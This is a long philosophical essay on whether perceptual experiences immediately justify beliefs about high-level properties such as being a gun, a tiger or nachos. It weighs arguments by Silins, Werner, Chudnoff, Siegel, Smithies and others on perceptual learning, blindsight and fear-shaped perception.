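One possible reason is that being a gun or a tiger is less closely tied to what the experience is like. According to the Phenomenology Constraint, which Silins states in order to criticise it, an experience gives you immediate justification for a belief only if the belief's content is part of the experience's phenomenal content. The constraint is attractive because a person who consciously sees a ball seems to have better justification for believing it is there than a person with blindsight, whose visual system merely registers it. It would also help explain why, in an example from *Seeing Through "The Veil of Perception"*, your experience can immediately justify you in believing that something is white, but hardly that it is a white light switch that someone bought on a Sunday.

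If the constraint is true, Twin Earth cases threaten the immediate justification of beliefs about natural kinds. Twin Ann's experience has the same phenomenal character as Ann's but doesn't represent a tiger, so Ann has no immediate justification for believing that the animal is a tiger, even if her experience represents one. This threat wouldn't extend to other high-level contents. Silins imagines a bomb-disposal officer who cuts a yellow wire and sees the timer freeze. If her experience represents the cut as causing the timer to freeze, it is hard to see how another experience with the same phenomenal character could fail to represent that too.

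Silins argues that the constraint is false anyway. Suppose you look at a basketball in good light and think, "That is orange." If experience immediately justifies any beliefs about your surroundings, it justifies this one. But your belief is about that particular ball. If an identical ball had been in its place, your experience would have felt the same, but your belief would have been about a different ball. So the content of your belief isn't part of the phenomenal content of your experience.

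This refutes the constraint as stated, but a conservative could narrow it to require only that phenomenal character fix the property your belief attributes. The basketball is no counterexample to that, because swapping the balls changes which object your belief is about but leaves the property the same. Ann's belief would still fail the test, because the property it attributes is being a tiger.

Liberals like Coudray, who think that vision groups things by their looks, can accept the narrower constraint, since a tiger and its lookalike belong to the same group. But then Ann's experience immediately justifies only the belief that the animal belongs to that group. To be justified in believing that it is a tiger, she also needs reason to think that local animals with that look are tigers.

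### Contents that depend on background beliefs

You probably couldn't see anything as a gun unless you had learned something about guns. If your background beliefs give an experience its content, perhaps they also give it its power to justify, and the justification it provides isn't immediate.

The usual reply is that the dependence may be merely causal. You may need to see red things to acquire the concept of red, but those experiences aren't your justification for believing that red is a colour. Silins accepts the distinction but says it shows only that the dependence could be harmless, and he considers two ways it might not be.

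On one proposal, your experience represents a tiger partly because you have justification for some other belief, such as that experiences like this one are a reliable sign of tigers. Silins finds this implausible. Suppose you get misleading evidence that things with that look aren't tigers, and carelessly ignore it. You would lose your justification for that other belief, but the animal would still look like a tiger to you.

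The other proposal is harder to dismiss. Alexa believes, without justification, that dogs with a certain look are sheepdogs, and because of this belief she sees a dog as a sheepdog. If her experience justified her in believing that it was a sheepdog, she could count the dog as evidence that dogs with that look are sheepdogs, and her unjustified belief would have helped to confirm itself. We could prevent this by saying that an experience which owes its content to a belief can justify only if you have justification for that belief. But then even a well-informed person's experience of a sheepdog doesn't give immediate justification.

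Silins answers that high-level content may not come from beliefs. Perhaps Alexa's expertise consists in an ability to recognise sheepdogs, and you don't need justification for an ability. This fits Siegel's example, in which pine trees come to look different through weeks of practice.

On this answer, the justification can still be immediate, but the worry about Alexa remains. Suppose she taught herself to pick out sheepdogs by guessing and never checked her guesses, until poodles came to look like sheepdogs to her. She has since forgotten how she learned, and has no general belief about what sheepdogs look like. It isn't obvious that she now has any more justification for calling a poodle a sheepdog than she had when she was guessing. If she doesn't, then what an experience can justify depends on its history as well as its content.

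### Seeming to see what makes a belief true

Chudnoff (2017), in *The epistemic significance of perceptual learning*, rejects the assumption that if an experience immediately justifies you in believing some of its content, it does so for all of it. Silins's conditional conclusion rests on this assumption, which Chudnoff calls "epistemic egalitarianism". Chudnoff calls his own view "epistemic elitism" and reports that Silins has told him that he now also thinks the assumption is false.

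Suppose one bar hides the middle of a dog and another hides the middle of an irregular blob. Chudnoff thinks that in both cases you see the object as continuing behind the bar in a particular way. It would be unreasonable to doubt that the dog continues that way, but reasonable to suspend judgement about the blob. He thinks this is because you have background information about dogs but not about blobs. So your experience represents the hidden middle of the dog but doesn't, by itself, justify any belief about it. Your experience does immediately justify believing that the dog has a tail, because you seem to see the tail.

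Chudnoff concludes that an experience immediately justifies you in believing that *p* only if it has "presentational phenomenology" with respect to *p*. An experience has this when it both represents that *p* and makes it seem as if you see whatever makes *p* true. He expects this to be a fairly demanding condition. Even if your experience represents that you should stop when you drive up to a red light, he thinks it is unlikely to make it seem as if you see what makes that true.

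Guns also seem to be a difficult case. In a glimpse, you can seem to see a barrel and a trigger, but if an object is a gun because of its function or its maker's intention, it is much less clear that you seem to see what makes it a gun. The belief that it is a gun would then need support from background information, which people who recognise guns at a glance often can't put into words.

Chudnoff thinks perceptual learning can supply this information. In 1955, James and Eleanor Gibson showed people a scribble for five seconds and then asked them to pick it out from others that differed in how many coils they had, how stretched they were and which way they faced. Adults needed about three runs through the cards to do this without mistakes, and children under about eight needed nearly seven. The original had four coils, but there is no report of anyone mentioning the number.

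Suppose a trained participant sees a scribble with five coils and judges that it isn't the original. On Chudnoff's account, the present experience immediately justifies the belief that this scribble has five coils. The justification for believing that the original had four coils comes from earlier experiences, and the present experience preserves that justification because the earlier ones shaped it. Your belief about the gun could likewise get part of its justification from your seeing guns years ago. Chudnoff accepts that a physical duplicate of the participant that suddenly came into existence would have the same experience and make the same judgement, but without justification.

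Brogaard and Gatzia (2017), in *The real epistemic significance of perceptual learning*, agree that experiences don't immediately justify everything they represent, but they propose a different test. On their test, an experience gives immediate justification when it feels so solid that it would persist even if you found out it was inaccurate, as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. They also deny that perceptual learning stores facts. The Gibsons' participants acquired a capacity to tell scribbles apart. That capacity isn't a reason to believe anything, but it gives people new experiences, which can immediately justify beliefs.

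Their best example is a chess expert who sees at once that a position is checkmate. It may not seem to her that she sees everything that makes it checkmate, but her experience feels solid and she doesn't hesitate. They cite a 1973 study by William Chase and Herbert Simon, in which a beginner, a strong player and a master reconstructed positions from memory. The beginner remembered 80% of the groupings as single pieces, and the master only 26%. This suggests that experts take in larger patterns, but a conservative can say that experts see an arrangement of pieces and judge that it is checkmate.

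Brogaard and Gatzia also object that Chudnoff's account requires the visual system to perform logical deductions, which they think it doesn't do. They seem to misread Chudnoff, who claims only that one justification depends on others. Silins's example of the unopened films shows that this can happen without anything in the participant's head deducing the conclusion.

Another of their examples may even support Chudnoff's view. In a 1987 experiment, novices sorted pictures of day-old chicks by sex. They got 60% right at first and 84% after reading brief instructions about which shapes to look for, while professionals averaged 72%. The novices who improved had learned a fact from the instructions, so their later judgements probably relied on background information.

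Brogaard and Gatzia report that Chudnoff's main objection to their view is that experiences can feel solid for bad reasons. Someone terrified of dogs may keep experiencing a playful spaniel as a threat, whatever the evidence, but this doesn't justify them in believing that it is one. Brogaard and Gatzia reply that their view applies to visual experiences, not emotions. This reply works only if the fear doesn't change how the dog looks.

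### Experiences shaped by fear

Siegel thinks that fear can change how things look, and that the resulting experience may be less able to justify a belief. In her example, Jill fears that Jack is angry with her, and this makes his face look angry to her when she sees him. In *The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel (2018) calls an experience "hijacked" when the process that produces it gives too much weight to what the person already thinks, wants or fears, and too little to information from their senses.

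In *Symposium on The Rationality of Perception*, Siegel compares such experiences with an ordinary one. If you are afraid you have run out of mustard, you can find out by looking in the fridge, and seeing the jar gives you good reason to believe it is there. Siegel uses "epistemic charge" to mean an experience's rational standing and the power to justify that goes with it. She says that your experience of the mustard has a baseline amount of this charge.

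If you open the fridge and see a gun in the ordinary way, you have good reason to believe that there is one, however surprising it is. But suppose you have an unreasonable fear that your flatmate is hiding a gun, and the fear makes a dark bottle in the fridge look like one. Seeing the bottle may feel exactly like seeing a gun. On Siegel's view, the experience has less than the baseline charge, so it gives you less reason to believe that there is a gun, or perhaps none. A prejudice that made a wrench in a stranger's hand look like a gun could have the same effect.

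Siegel explains the loss by saying that an experience can be the conclusion of an unconscious inference. If you infer something from an unjustified belief, your conclusion is unjustified too, and she thinks an experience can inherit a defect in the same way. She doesn't say that Jill is to blame for the defect. Jill's justification also hasn't been defeated in the usual sense, since she has no evidence that her fear is affecting what she sees. Experience to Belief has exceptions if a hijacked experience can lose all its power to justify, but the principle could survive if the experience loses only some, because it doesn't specify how much justification an experience gives.

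Siegel grants for the sake of argument that it can be proper to rely more on expectations in fog, when the senses provide poor information, and she thinks that a chess expert's background knowledge can improve the rational standing of the expert's experience. Andy Clark agrees that experiences can be rational or irrational, but he judges them by whether the person's perceptual system remains open to correction over time. Jill's does, so he doesn't count her experience as hijacked. Siegel replies with the example of someone who concludes that the guests left a party at midnight because they were afraid the snacks would give them sunburn. This is bad reasoning, even if the person drops the theory as soon as they discuss it with anyone.

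That is true of reasoning, but it helps Siegel only if experiences are enough like the conclusions of reasoning. In *Consciousness and Knowledge*, Brogaard and Chudnoff doubt that they are. They point out that Jill bases her belief on how Jack looks, not on her earlier suspicion. Reasoning passes on whatever justification its premises have, but Brogaard and Chudnoff suggest that experiences create new justification because of their distinctive phenomenology. Even if experiences share every feature that makes beliefs pass on their defects, this phenomenology might prevent experiences from doing so.

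This reply is coherent, but it commits Brogaard and Chudnoff to saying that Jill gains some justification from an experience that her own suspicion produced. They discuss a similar case from Peter Markie, in which a pebble looks like gold to an expert because of her training, and to a novice because he wants to find gold. It is hard to believe that the novice is as well justified as the expert. They could perhaps say that the expert's record of being right gives her extra justification, but that would not explain why the novice should have any.

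Stokes objects, in a review of *The Rationality of Perception*, that a theory of what people ought to believe should rest on how human perception works, not just on the undisputed possibility of creatures whose fears alter what they see. Researchers disagree about whether fears and beliefs change what people see or only what they judge. In the follow-up to Payne's task, people who had called a tool a gun usually corrected themselves, which is one reason for caution about claiming that prejudice changed what they saw. If a prejudice affects only someone's hasty answer, their experience of the wrench keeps its full power to justify belief, and their mistake is to ignore good evidence rather than to trust a bad experience.

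### Unconscious perception

Jill is conscious of how Jack looks to her, but Berger, Nanay and Quilty-Dunn argue in *Unconscious Perceptual Justification* that perceptual states can justify beliefs without being conscious. They describe P.S., a patient whom John Marshall and Peter Halligan studied in 1988. Because of brain damage, she had no conscious experience of the left side of what was in front of her. The experimenters showed her pictures of two houses, one with flames coming from its left side, and asked which she would rather live in. She thought the question was silly because the houses looked the same to her. When they made her choose, she picked the house that wasn't burning about 75–80% of the time.

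Berger and colleagues think that P.S. saw the flames unconsciously and that this justified her in believing, also unconsciously, that one house was on fire. They say that if she had usually chosen the burning house, it would have reflected badly on her reasonableness. If they are right, an unconscious state can justify a high-level belief. They acknowledge that Ian Phillips has questioned whether she was unconscious of the flames or just reluctant to report them.

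Some philosophers think that only conscious perception can justify beliefs, and Berger and colleagues next challenge them to explain why. If consciousness isn't a matter of what a state does in the mind, they see no explanation of why it should make a state better able to justify beliefs. If it is, they argue that the leading theories don't explain this either. On the global workspace theory, for instance, a state is conscious when it is available to many other systems in the brain. That affects how many beliefs the state influences, but a state can give you a good reason that you never use, just as a law can forbid something that nobody tries to do.

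Smithies, in *Perception and the External World*, takes the opposite view, that perception justifies beliefs about our surroundings if and only if it has some phenomenal character. He points out that people with blindsight don't form beliefs about things in the blind area on the basis of unconscious perception. They treat their answers as guesses, and are surprised to learn how often they are right. This seems perfectly reasonable, but if unconscious perception justified those beliefs, they would be failing to respond to good evidence. By the same reasoning, P.S. was right to think the question silly, however well her guesses turned out.

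One objection is that unconscious perception does give people with blindsight justification, but that their doubts about their own reliability defeat it. To avoid this complication, Smithies considers a "super-blindsighter", adapted from an example of Ned Block's, who spontaneously forms accurate beliefs about her blind area. He thinks that she doesn't have justification for these beliefs either. He relies on a principle he calls Level Bridging, which says that you have justification to believe that *p* if and only if you have justification to believe that you have this justification. A conscious experience can meet this condition, because you can tell by introspection how things seem to you and work out that this gives you a reason for your belief. The super-blindsighter can't do this, because she has no conscious experience of the blind area to introspect.

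Smithies argues in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight* (2019) that without such a principle, someone could have justification to believe "There is an X there, and I have no justification to believe it," which sounds absurd. Eric Thomson replied in a comment on the post that the person should say only that they don't know whether their belief is justified. Smithies thinks that this, too, is irrational.

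Smithies can therefore explain why consciousness matters, but his explanation depends on Level Bridging. Many reliabilists will reject that principle. They think a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can tell. Berger and colleagues also observe that children and squirrels seem to have justified beliefs, although they probably can't think of their perceptual states as reasons. Smithies can answer that his principle requires them only to have justification for believing that they have reasons, not to form that belief. *Seeing Through "The Veil of Perception"* favours a middle position, on which a sighted person simply has more justification than a person with blindsight.

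The disagreement affects what we can learn from the justification test. Smithies accepts that unconscious states in blindsight represent things, but thinks they don't justify any beliefs. If he is right, we can't learn anything about such a state's content from what it justifies. If Berger and colleagues are right, we could use the test on any output of the visual system, conscious or not, including the ones Byrne wants to ask about.

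## Justified beliefs about kinds without justified beliefs about shape and colour

Experience to Belief runs from what an experience represents to what it justifies. Werner reasons in the opposite direction in *An Epistemic Argument for Liberalism about Perceptual Content*. His argument comes to the following:

1. Many of the experiences that ordinary people have can justify beliefs about a thing's high-level properties without justifying beliefs about the low-level properties that make these up.
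2. If an experience alone gives someone defeasible justification for beliefs about a property, then, other things being equal, it represents that property.
3. So some experiences represent high-level properties, and liberalism is true.

Conservatives think that your glimpse of the stranger's hand justifies beliefs about the object's colour and outline, and that you need background knowledge to move from those beliefs to the belief that it is a gun. If the glimpse doesn't justify any beliefs about colour or outline, you can't have reached the belief about the gun that way. The glimpse then seems to justify that belief by itself and so, by the second premise, to represent a gun. Philosophers have offered counterexamples to the second premise, but the argument fails without them if the first premise is false.

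Werner draws a stronger conclusion than liberalism needs, that some experiences represent high-level properties without representing low-level ones. This doesn't follow from the two premises alone, because an experience might represent an object's shape without justifying any belief about it. Chudnoff thinks this happens when the middle of a dog is hidden. Werner's conclusion would also be surprising, since Siegel and many other liberals think that people see high-level properties partly by seeing low-level ones.

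### Doing without introspection

If the argument works, liberals no longer have to compare what different experiences are like. Werner himself relied on such a comparison in 2014. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception*, he imagined two people watching a father hug his child. One is moved, while the other, whose capacity for emotional empathy is impaired, feels nothing. Werner explained the difference by arguing that only the first person's experience represents the hug as good.

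Pekka Väyrynen replies that an implicit inference would explain such contrasts just as well. In his example, a winemaker tastes various qualities in a wine and classifies it as fine on that basis, while a connoisseur says he can taste the fineness too. Väyrynen thinks they may taste exactly the same qualities, and that the connoisseur has become so used to inferring fineness from them that he takes himself to be tasting it. Introspection is unlikely to show whether this is right, for the reason Helton gives about very fast thoughts.

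Werner argues that an inference, however fast and habitual, can justify its conclusion only if you have justification for its premises. So if the connoisseur's experience gave him no justification for beliefs about the wine's other qualities, an inference from those qualities couldn't explain how he was justified in believing that the wine was fine.

The argument also covers cases that contrast arguments may not. Bayne and McClelland (2018), in *Ensemble representation and the contents of visual experience*, point out that Siegel's and Bayne's contrasts rely on people being able to learn or lose the ability to recognise things while still seeing colours and shapes. If people can neither learn nor lose a perceptual ability separately from seeing colours and shapes, there may be no contrast to describe, but we can still ask what their experiences justify.

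Introspection still plays a role, though, because the obvious way to find out whether an experience justifies beliefs about shape and colour is to ask people what shapes and colours they saw. If they can't say, they may have had no justification for any such belief, or they may have had justification they can't put into words. Only the first possibility would support Werner's premise.

### A plate of nachos

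Silins sets out an argument close to Werner's in order to criticise it. In the example, you see a huge plate of nachos, with yellow triangles, green circles of jalapeño and red cubes of tomato, all partly hidden under sour cream. Colours is the proposition that specifies the colour, shape and location of everything you can see on the plate, and Nachos is the proposition that there are nachos in front of you. You are rightly much more confident of Nachos than of Colours.

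If you believed Nachos solely because you had inferred it from Colours, you couldn't have more justification for Nachos than for Colours, since an inference can't give its conclusion more support than its premises have. But you do have more, so your justification for Nachos doesn't come from Colours and, according to the argument, must be immediate. The same reasoning would apply whenever you are surer of what something is than of exactly how it looks.

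Silins accepts the point about inference but denies that the inference has to start from anything as detailed as Colours. You might instead rely on the premise that the thing in front of you looks like *this*, meaning that it has roughly certain colours and shapes in roughly a certain arrangement. Together with your background belief that things which look like this are nachos, that premise lets you infer Nachos. You can be just as sure of the coarse premise as you are of the conclusion, even though you would struggle to say what "this" amounts to.

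The nachos case also falls short for another reason. Werner needs an experience that justifies a belief about a kind but no beliefs about colour or shape, and the case shows only that people often lack justification for long, exact descriptions. If Colours lists twenty details and you are 95% sure of each, independently of the rest, the probability that all twenty are correct is about 36% (0.95^20). So you can have very little reason to believe Colours as a whole while having excellent reason to believe every item in it.

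You could also be wrong about three of the twenty details and still have good reason to think that you were looking at nachos. The details can support the conclusion together, just as several slightly unreliable witnesses can be convincing when they agree. Nachos could then be better supported than Colours, and even than any single detail, although all its support came from the details. Silins's principle about inference doesn't rule this out, because it concerns conclusions that depend on one premise being true.

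A liberal might object that the premise "it looks like this" is trivial if "this" just means the plate's present look, since everything looks the way it looks. The background belief would then have to supply all the justification. But you have never seen a plate exactly like this one, so before you can apply what you know about nachos to it, you must group its look with the looks of earlier plates. The liberal can say that grouping it with them is already a way of seeing it as nachos.

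Conservatives can answer that you are classifying the plate only by its coarse pattern of colours and shapes, which a plastic model in a restaurant window could share. But Coudray counts even the look that a cat shares with its replicas as a high-level property, so a conservative who uses Silins's reply must hold that the coarse look is only an imprecise colour, shape and arrangement. Silins describes it this way, and the description seems adequate for nachos.

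Some high-level properties, such as being dangerous, have no common look for the coarse premise to describe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Justin McBrayer's suggestion that perception can justify you in judging a rattlesnake or a loaded gun to be dangerous, although they look nothing alike. The conservative can accommodate this by supposing that you have separate background beliefs about things that look like rattlesnakes and things that look like guns. These beliefs may differ in strength. A loaded gun looks much like an unloaded one, so you will usually have better reason to believe that something is a gun than that it is dangerous.

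In a footnote, Silins adds that your justification might not be immediate even if no belief about colours or shapes plays a part in it. It could depend on your having reason to think that your experiences are reliable. Werner's argument would then fail even if its first premise were true, because the experience alone wouldn't justify the belief about nachos. But the same would apply to beliefs about colour, so conservatives who think that experience immediately justifies you in believing that a tomato is red can't use this objection.

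### Clues that people can't describe

Alan Millar offers a different reason for thinking that people don't infer what they recognise. In a passage Silins quotes, Millar can tell that a friend has spotted his dog from how the friend moves and which way he is facing. Millar would find it hard to describe these clues, just as he would the features by which he recognises a familiar face. He concludes that we should think of such cases as "recognition rather than reasoning from evidence".

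Silins replies that you might solve a long, difficult logic puzzle and afterwards be unable to say how you did it. You would still have reached the answer by inference. So a clue can contribute to your justification even if you have only poor access to it.

The comparison is imperfect, because someone who solves a puzzle has each step in mind at some point and could probably work through it again, whereas you may never have had the features of your friend's face in mind as premises. But the puzzle still shows all Silins needs to show, which is that being unable to state any premises is poor evidence that there weren't any.

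In *The Scope of Perceptual Knowledge*, Millar (2000) gives a further reason, which doesn't depend on what people can describe. He holds that inference is something a person does, and that processes inside their visual system don't count as inference. You can know by sight that something is a bottle of milk because you respond to how it looks, without first forming a belief about how it looks. This ability can take training. As a student, Millar learned to tell some sixty varieties of potato apart by the look of the plants. To people with this training, King Edwards looked very different from Pentland Crowns. Millar couldn't tell them apart before the training, and he says he no longer can.

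Even if Millar is right that he inferred nothing when he recognised a King Edward as a student, his experience could still have justified beliefs about the plant's colour and shape. The plant was in plain view, so he presumably had as much justification for such beliefs as anyone with good eyesight, though he didn't use them as premises. He may also have been unable to say which features set King Edwards apart, but a belief about those features is a belief about the variety, and nobody expects a glance at one plant to justify it.

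A liberal could therefore replace Werner's first premise with a weaker one, on which experiences often justify beliefs about low-level properties too, but the justification for the belief about the kind doesn't depend on this. That would avoid the implausible claim that seeing a potato plant in plain view justifies no beliefs about its shape. But it would also give up the main attraction of Werner's argument, which is that conservatives can't appeal to low-level justification if there isn't any. Liberals would need some other way to show that the justification for the belief about the kind doesn't depend on it.

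### A face, a distant bird and a glimpse of a gun

Faces seem a poor example for Werner's purposes. You may be unable to describe your friend's nose, but while looking at it you can pick out a drawing that matches it. If your friend shaves off his eyebrows, you may notice that something has changed before you can say what. You evidently have a good deal of justification for beliefs about the shapes in front of you, but lack the words to describe them.

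A birdwatcher can identify a distant bird without her experience justifying some low-level beliefs about it, such as beliefs about its colour. Suppose she recognises a kestrel against a bright sky. All she can see is a dark shape, so her experience gives her no reason to believe that its back is reddish-brown. If she believes this, it is because she knows what colour kestrels are, and her low-level belief about colour is based on her high-level belief that the bird is a kestrel.

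But she didn't recognise the bird by the colour of its back. She could see it hovering with its tail spread, and its outline and movement are low-level properties too. Werner's premise would require that her experience not justify beliefs about these either. She also knows which birds live in the area, so her experience alone may not justify her belief about its kind.

She might find it hard to say what was distinctive about the bird's movement. In 1954, C. F. A. Pantin described a method in which a biologist identifies a species by answering yes or no to a series of questions about its characters. The Nature Institute's *Perception* contrasts this method with recognition, and claims that we can't specify the elements of recognition in such terms. That may be true, but a birdwatcher who couldn't answer the questions might still be able to pick the right bird from a page of silhouettes.

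A brief glimpse of a gun is the most promising of these cases. Suppose you see an object for a tenth of a second and are sure it was a gun, but can't say whether it was black or silver, whether its barrel was long or short, or which way it was pointing. You might even do badly at picking it out from pictures. Your experience may seem to have justified you in believing that there was a gun while giving you almost no information about its shape.

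Conservatives can reply that you might have had justification for a coarser belief, for instance that a thin part stuck out from a thicker one. Or you might have had justification for more detailed beliefs at first but lost it within a second, as the details faded and only the word "gun" stayed with you. Werner's argument works only if you lacked the justification during the experience, not just when someone asked you about it.

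A conservative could also grant that you had no justification for beliefs about the object's shape, and conclude that you weren't justified in believing that it was a gun. You felt sure, but people who answer in a hurry can mistake a wrench for a gun, as they did in Payne's experiments. If you have often been right after such glimpses, you would have a reason to trust yourself, but it would come from your record and not from the glimpse alone.

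### Judging averages

Experiments on averages come closest to showing the sort of justification Werner describes. Bayne and McClelland discuss a 2001 experiment by Dan Ariely, who showed people a set of dots of different sizes for half a second, and then a single test dot. The participants did no better than chance at saying whether the test dot had been in the set, even though dots that hadn't been in it differed in size by at least 18% from those that had. But they could tell whether the test dot was larger or smaller than the set's average, even when the difference was as little as 4%.

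In a 2011 experiment, Jason Haberman and David Whitney showed people sixteen faces for a second and then, after a half-second gap, showed them again with four changed from one extreme of expression to the other. People were good at saying which set was happier on average, even when they couldn't identify any of the faces that had changed.

Bayne and McClelland argue that people have immediate justification for these judgements about averages. A critic who thinks the judgements rest on beliefs about individual dots or faces has to say which ones. The judgements are too accurate for people to be extrapolating from only three or four items. And if participants in the second experiment had extrapolated from a few faces, those faces would have had to include one that changed, and the participants should have been able to point it out.

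Alternatively, people might consciously experience all the faces but be able to report only a few. Bayne and McClelland respond that it is highly controversial whether anyone has experiences they can't report. They also think an experience can justify a belief only to the extent that the person has access to it.

The critic could also argue that people have rough access to the size of every dot. If their errors about the individual dots are independent, many will cancel out in the average. With sixteen dots, the typical error in the average is a quarter of the typical error for a single dot, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of dots. Someone who often misjudged a single dot by 18% would typically misjudge the average by only about 4.5%. So many weakly justified beliefs about individual dots could give people strong justification for a belief about the average.

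This explanation fits the faces less well, because even a rough impression of each face should have let people notice a change from one extreme to the other. But they may have forgotten the individual faces during the gap and remembered only how happy the faces were overall.

Averages are also different from kinds. Bayne and McClelland doubt there is a definite answer to whether average size is a high-level property, and a conservative could add it to the low-level list, since an average size is still a size. The experiments are useful to Werner for their method, which tests what people can tell about a whole and about its parts without relying on their descriptions of what they saw.

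### Testing for missing justification

A similar experiment could use guns and objects of much the same shape, such as electric drills. Participants would see one for a fraction of a second and then answer a question about one detail, such as its tilt, its colour or the length of its barrel. The experimenter would choose the detail at random after the object disappeared, so that participants couldn't prepare for it. They would answer by choosing between two pictures, so that they wouldn't need to describe anything. Some pairs of pictures should differ only in coarse ways, because Silins's reply relies on coarse beliefs.

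If participants did well on whichever detail the experimenter asked about, their experience would have carried information about all the details, and they would only have had trouble reporting it. If they could tell guns from drills but did no better than chance on any detail, even coarse ones, that would favour Werner.

However, choosing correctly isn't enough to show that someone had justification, since people with blindsight also guess better than chance. The experimenter should therefore ask participants how sure they are, and let them say that they have no idea. Bayne and McClelland cite an experiment by Zohar Bronfman and colleagues that did something like this. Participants had to report one letter from an array and judge how varied the colours of some other letters were. The experimenters discouraged guessing about the colours, and gave participants a button to press if they had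 no impression of the colours.

If participants in the experiment with guns were confident about a detail when they were right about it and unsure when they were wrong, that would be good evidence that they had justification they couldn't put into words. If they said they had no impression of any detail, but were confident and correct that the object was a gun, it would be more plausible that they lacked this justification. Berger and colleagues could still disagree, since they think unconscious states can justify beliefs.

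No result could show that participants' visual systems were insensitive to shape, because if people can tell guns from drills by sight, their visual systems must be responding to some visible difference between them. Werner's premise can be true only if the visual system can use such a difference without giving the person any justification for a belief about it. Conservatives could also still say that participants briefly had this justification, inferred that the object was a gun, and then forgot its shape. The experimenter could make this less likely by asking sooner, but couldn't rule it out, because participants always answer after they have seen the object.

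## Whether an experience represents everything it justifies

Suppose your glimpse of the stranger's hand immediately justified you in believing that he was holding a gun. To conclude that the glimpse represented a gun, a liberal needs a further premise connecting what an experience justifies with what it represents. One candidate is Belief to Experience, Silins's principle that an experience represents any high-level proposition it immediately justifies you in believing. Another is Werner's second premise in *An Epistemic Argument for Liberalism about Perceptual Content*, that an experience represents a property if the experience "alone" justifies beliefs about that property, "other things being equal".

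Silins notes that his version of the thesis would allow a "transcendental argument" for liberalism, which says that if people have immediately justified beliefs about kinds, and could have them only if experiences represented kinds, then experiences represent kinds. He thinks this argument fails because he rejects the thesis.

### What Werner's qualifications add

"Alone" plays roughly the same role as "immediate" does for Silins, but it has two readings. The weaker is just that the justification is immediate. The stronger is that nothing else about you may contribute to the justification, including your abilities and any reflection on the experience. The stronger reading protects the premise from more counterexamples, but it also makes the premise harder to apply to guns, since your glimpse would have given little justification to someone who had never learned to recognise them.

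A single counterexample refutes Belief to Experience. Werner's premise holds only "other things being equal", so it survives a counterexample if something unusual about the example explains why the content is missing. The phrase needs some limit, because the premise would be empty if every counterexample could be dismissed this way. A fair rule is that other things are equal when nothing except matching content explains why the experience justifies the belief.

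Neither version helps liberals if experiences never justify beliefs about our surroundings by themselves. Wright and Cohen think they don't, and Byrne (2013), in *Perception and conceptual content*, gives reasons for denying, on one natural interpretation, that experiences justify beliefs at all. In an earlier paper, *Seeing Through "The Veil of Perception"*, Silins suggests we could instead ask which beliefs an experience can justify with help only from some privileged set of background beliefs, such as those that don't rest on experience. The same counterexamples would arise, so it is simpler to keep talking about immediate justification.

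### Knowing that you are having an experience

When you look at a tomato, your experience can justify you in believing that you are having that experience. Silins thinks the experience itself is the best candidate for what justifies this belief, since you don't seem to have a second experience of the first. Yet your experience seems to represent the tomato and not itself. John Searle, Terry Horgan and Uriah Kriegel would dispute this, because they think experiences represent themselves.

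The example works by analogy. If experiences immediately justify some beliefs whose contents they lack, and nothing sets beliefs about kinds apart, then we should doubt that beliefs about kinds require matching content. A liberal can reply that beliefs about your own experience are special, for a reason given in Silins's earlier paper. Learning about the Müller-Lyer illusion removes your justification for believing that the lines are unequal, but not for believing that you have an experience of lines that look unequal. So it is reasonable to limit the principle to beliefs about the surroundings.

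The word "alone" excludes this example only if introspection counts as a further contribution. The phrase "other things being equal" excludes it more easily, because the justification has another explanation, namely that the belief is about the state that justifies it.

### Comparing colours and counting dots

Another of Silins's examples does concern the surroundings. When you look at a clear blue sea, your experience can make it obvious that the sea's colour is more like purple than like yellow. He thinks you can see this by reflecting on the experience, without relying on background beliefs. But it is hard to believe that the experience represents how blue compares with purple and yellow.

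You might suspect that you are relying on what you know about purple and yellow. Silins considers a similar worry about judging that someone looks more like Matt Damon than Ben Affleck, which draws on knowledge of the two actors. To remove the need for that knowledge, he turns to the conditional claim that if Damon looks this way and Affleck looks that way, then the person in front of you looks more like Damon. You could be justified in believing this without knowing what either actor looks like. He thinks it would be outrageous to count anything so complicated as part of your experience's phenomenal content.

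The supposition removes the background knowledge, but it also reduces what the experience contributes to the justification. You see how the person looks, and then you compare that look with two others. Similarly, you see the shade of the sea and then think about how it relates to other colours. Silins can reply that making a comparison doesn't require relying on another belief, so the justification is still immediate by his definition. That seems right, so a principle about immediate justification needs some further restriction. The example doesn't refute Werner's premise if "alone" has its stronger sense, because you have to reflect on the experience as well as have it.

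Silins's earlier paper adds an example about number. Someone shows you a card with eleven large dots on it, too briefly for you to count them. You gain some reason to be more confident that there are exactly eleven dots, and some reason to be more confident that there are exactly ten. They can't both be true, and your experience doesn't represent the card as having two different numbers of dots. So the experience immediately supports at least one proposition that isn't among its contents.

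A bad glimpse of a dark object might likewise make you slightly more confident that it is a gun, that it is a phone and that it is a drill. If an experience represented everything it made you more confident of, the glimpse would represent the object as all three. Liberals should therefore apply the principle only where an experience justifies an outright belief. Silins accepts that this restriction deals with the case of the dots, but not with the comparison of colours. The restriction also prevents liberals from using the principle on glimpses that leave you unsure what you saw.

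### What follows from seeing scarlet

Seeing a scarlet cup can justify you in believing that the cup is coloured and that it isn't green. The belief that it is coloured is probably not a counterexample to the view that an experience represents everything it justifies you in believing, because your experience could represent the cup as coloured by representing it as scarlet. Silins observes that an experience represents something as red by representing it as a more specific shade. He calls red an "indirect" content, meaning one that the experience has at least partly because it has another.

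It is less plausible that the experience represents the cup as not green. Berger and Rosenthal, for example, deny that the mental qualities involved in perception can represent negations. A liberal could say that an experience represents whatever has to be true for it to be accurate. An experience of a cup as scarlet all over can't be accurate if the cup is green, so it would represent the cup as not green. Helton and Nanay (2023), in *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief*, raise a problem for a similar proposal about beliefs, which counts a belief as perceptual if it is true in every possible situation in which the perceptual state behind it is accurate. The belief that 2 + 2 = 4 would then be perceptual, because it is true in every possible situation. By the same reasoning, the liberal's proposal would imply that every experience represents that 2 + 2 = 4.

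Leaving out necessary truths wouldn't solve the problem. If your experience of the scarlet cup is accurate, it follows that the cup isn't a green gun. The experience would then represent something about guns, and even conservatives would have to accept that it had a high-level content, which would settle the dispute too easily.

A better answer is that your experience doesn't immediately justify the belief that the cup isn't green. You have reason to believe it because you have reason to believe that the cup is scarlet and that nothing is both scarlet and green all over. Both "immediate" and "alone" then exclude the example.

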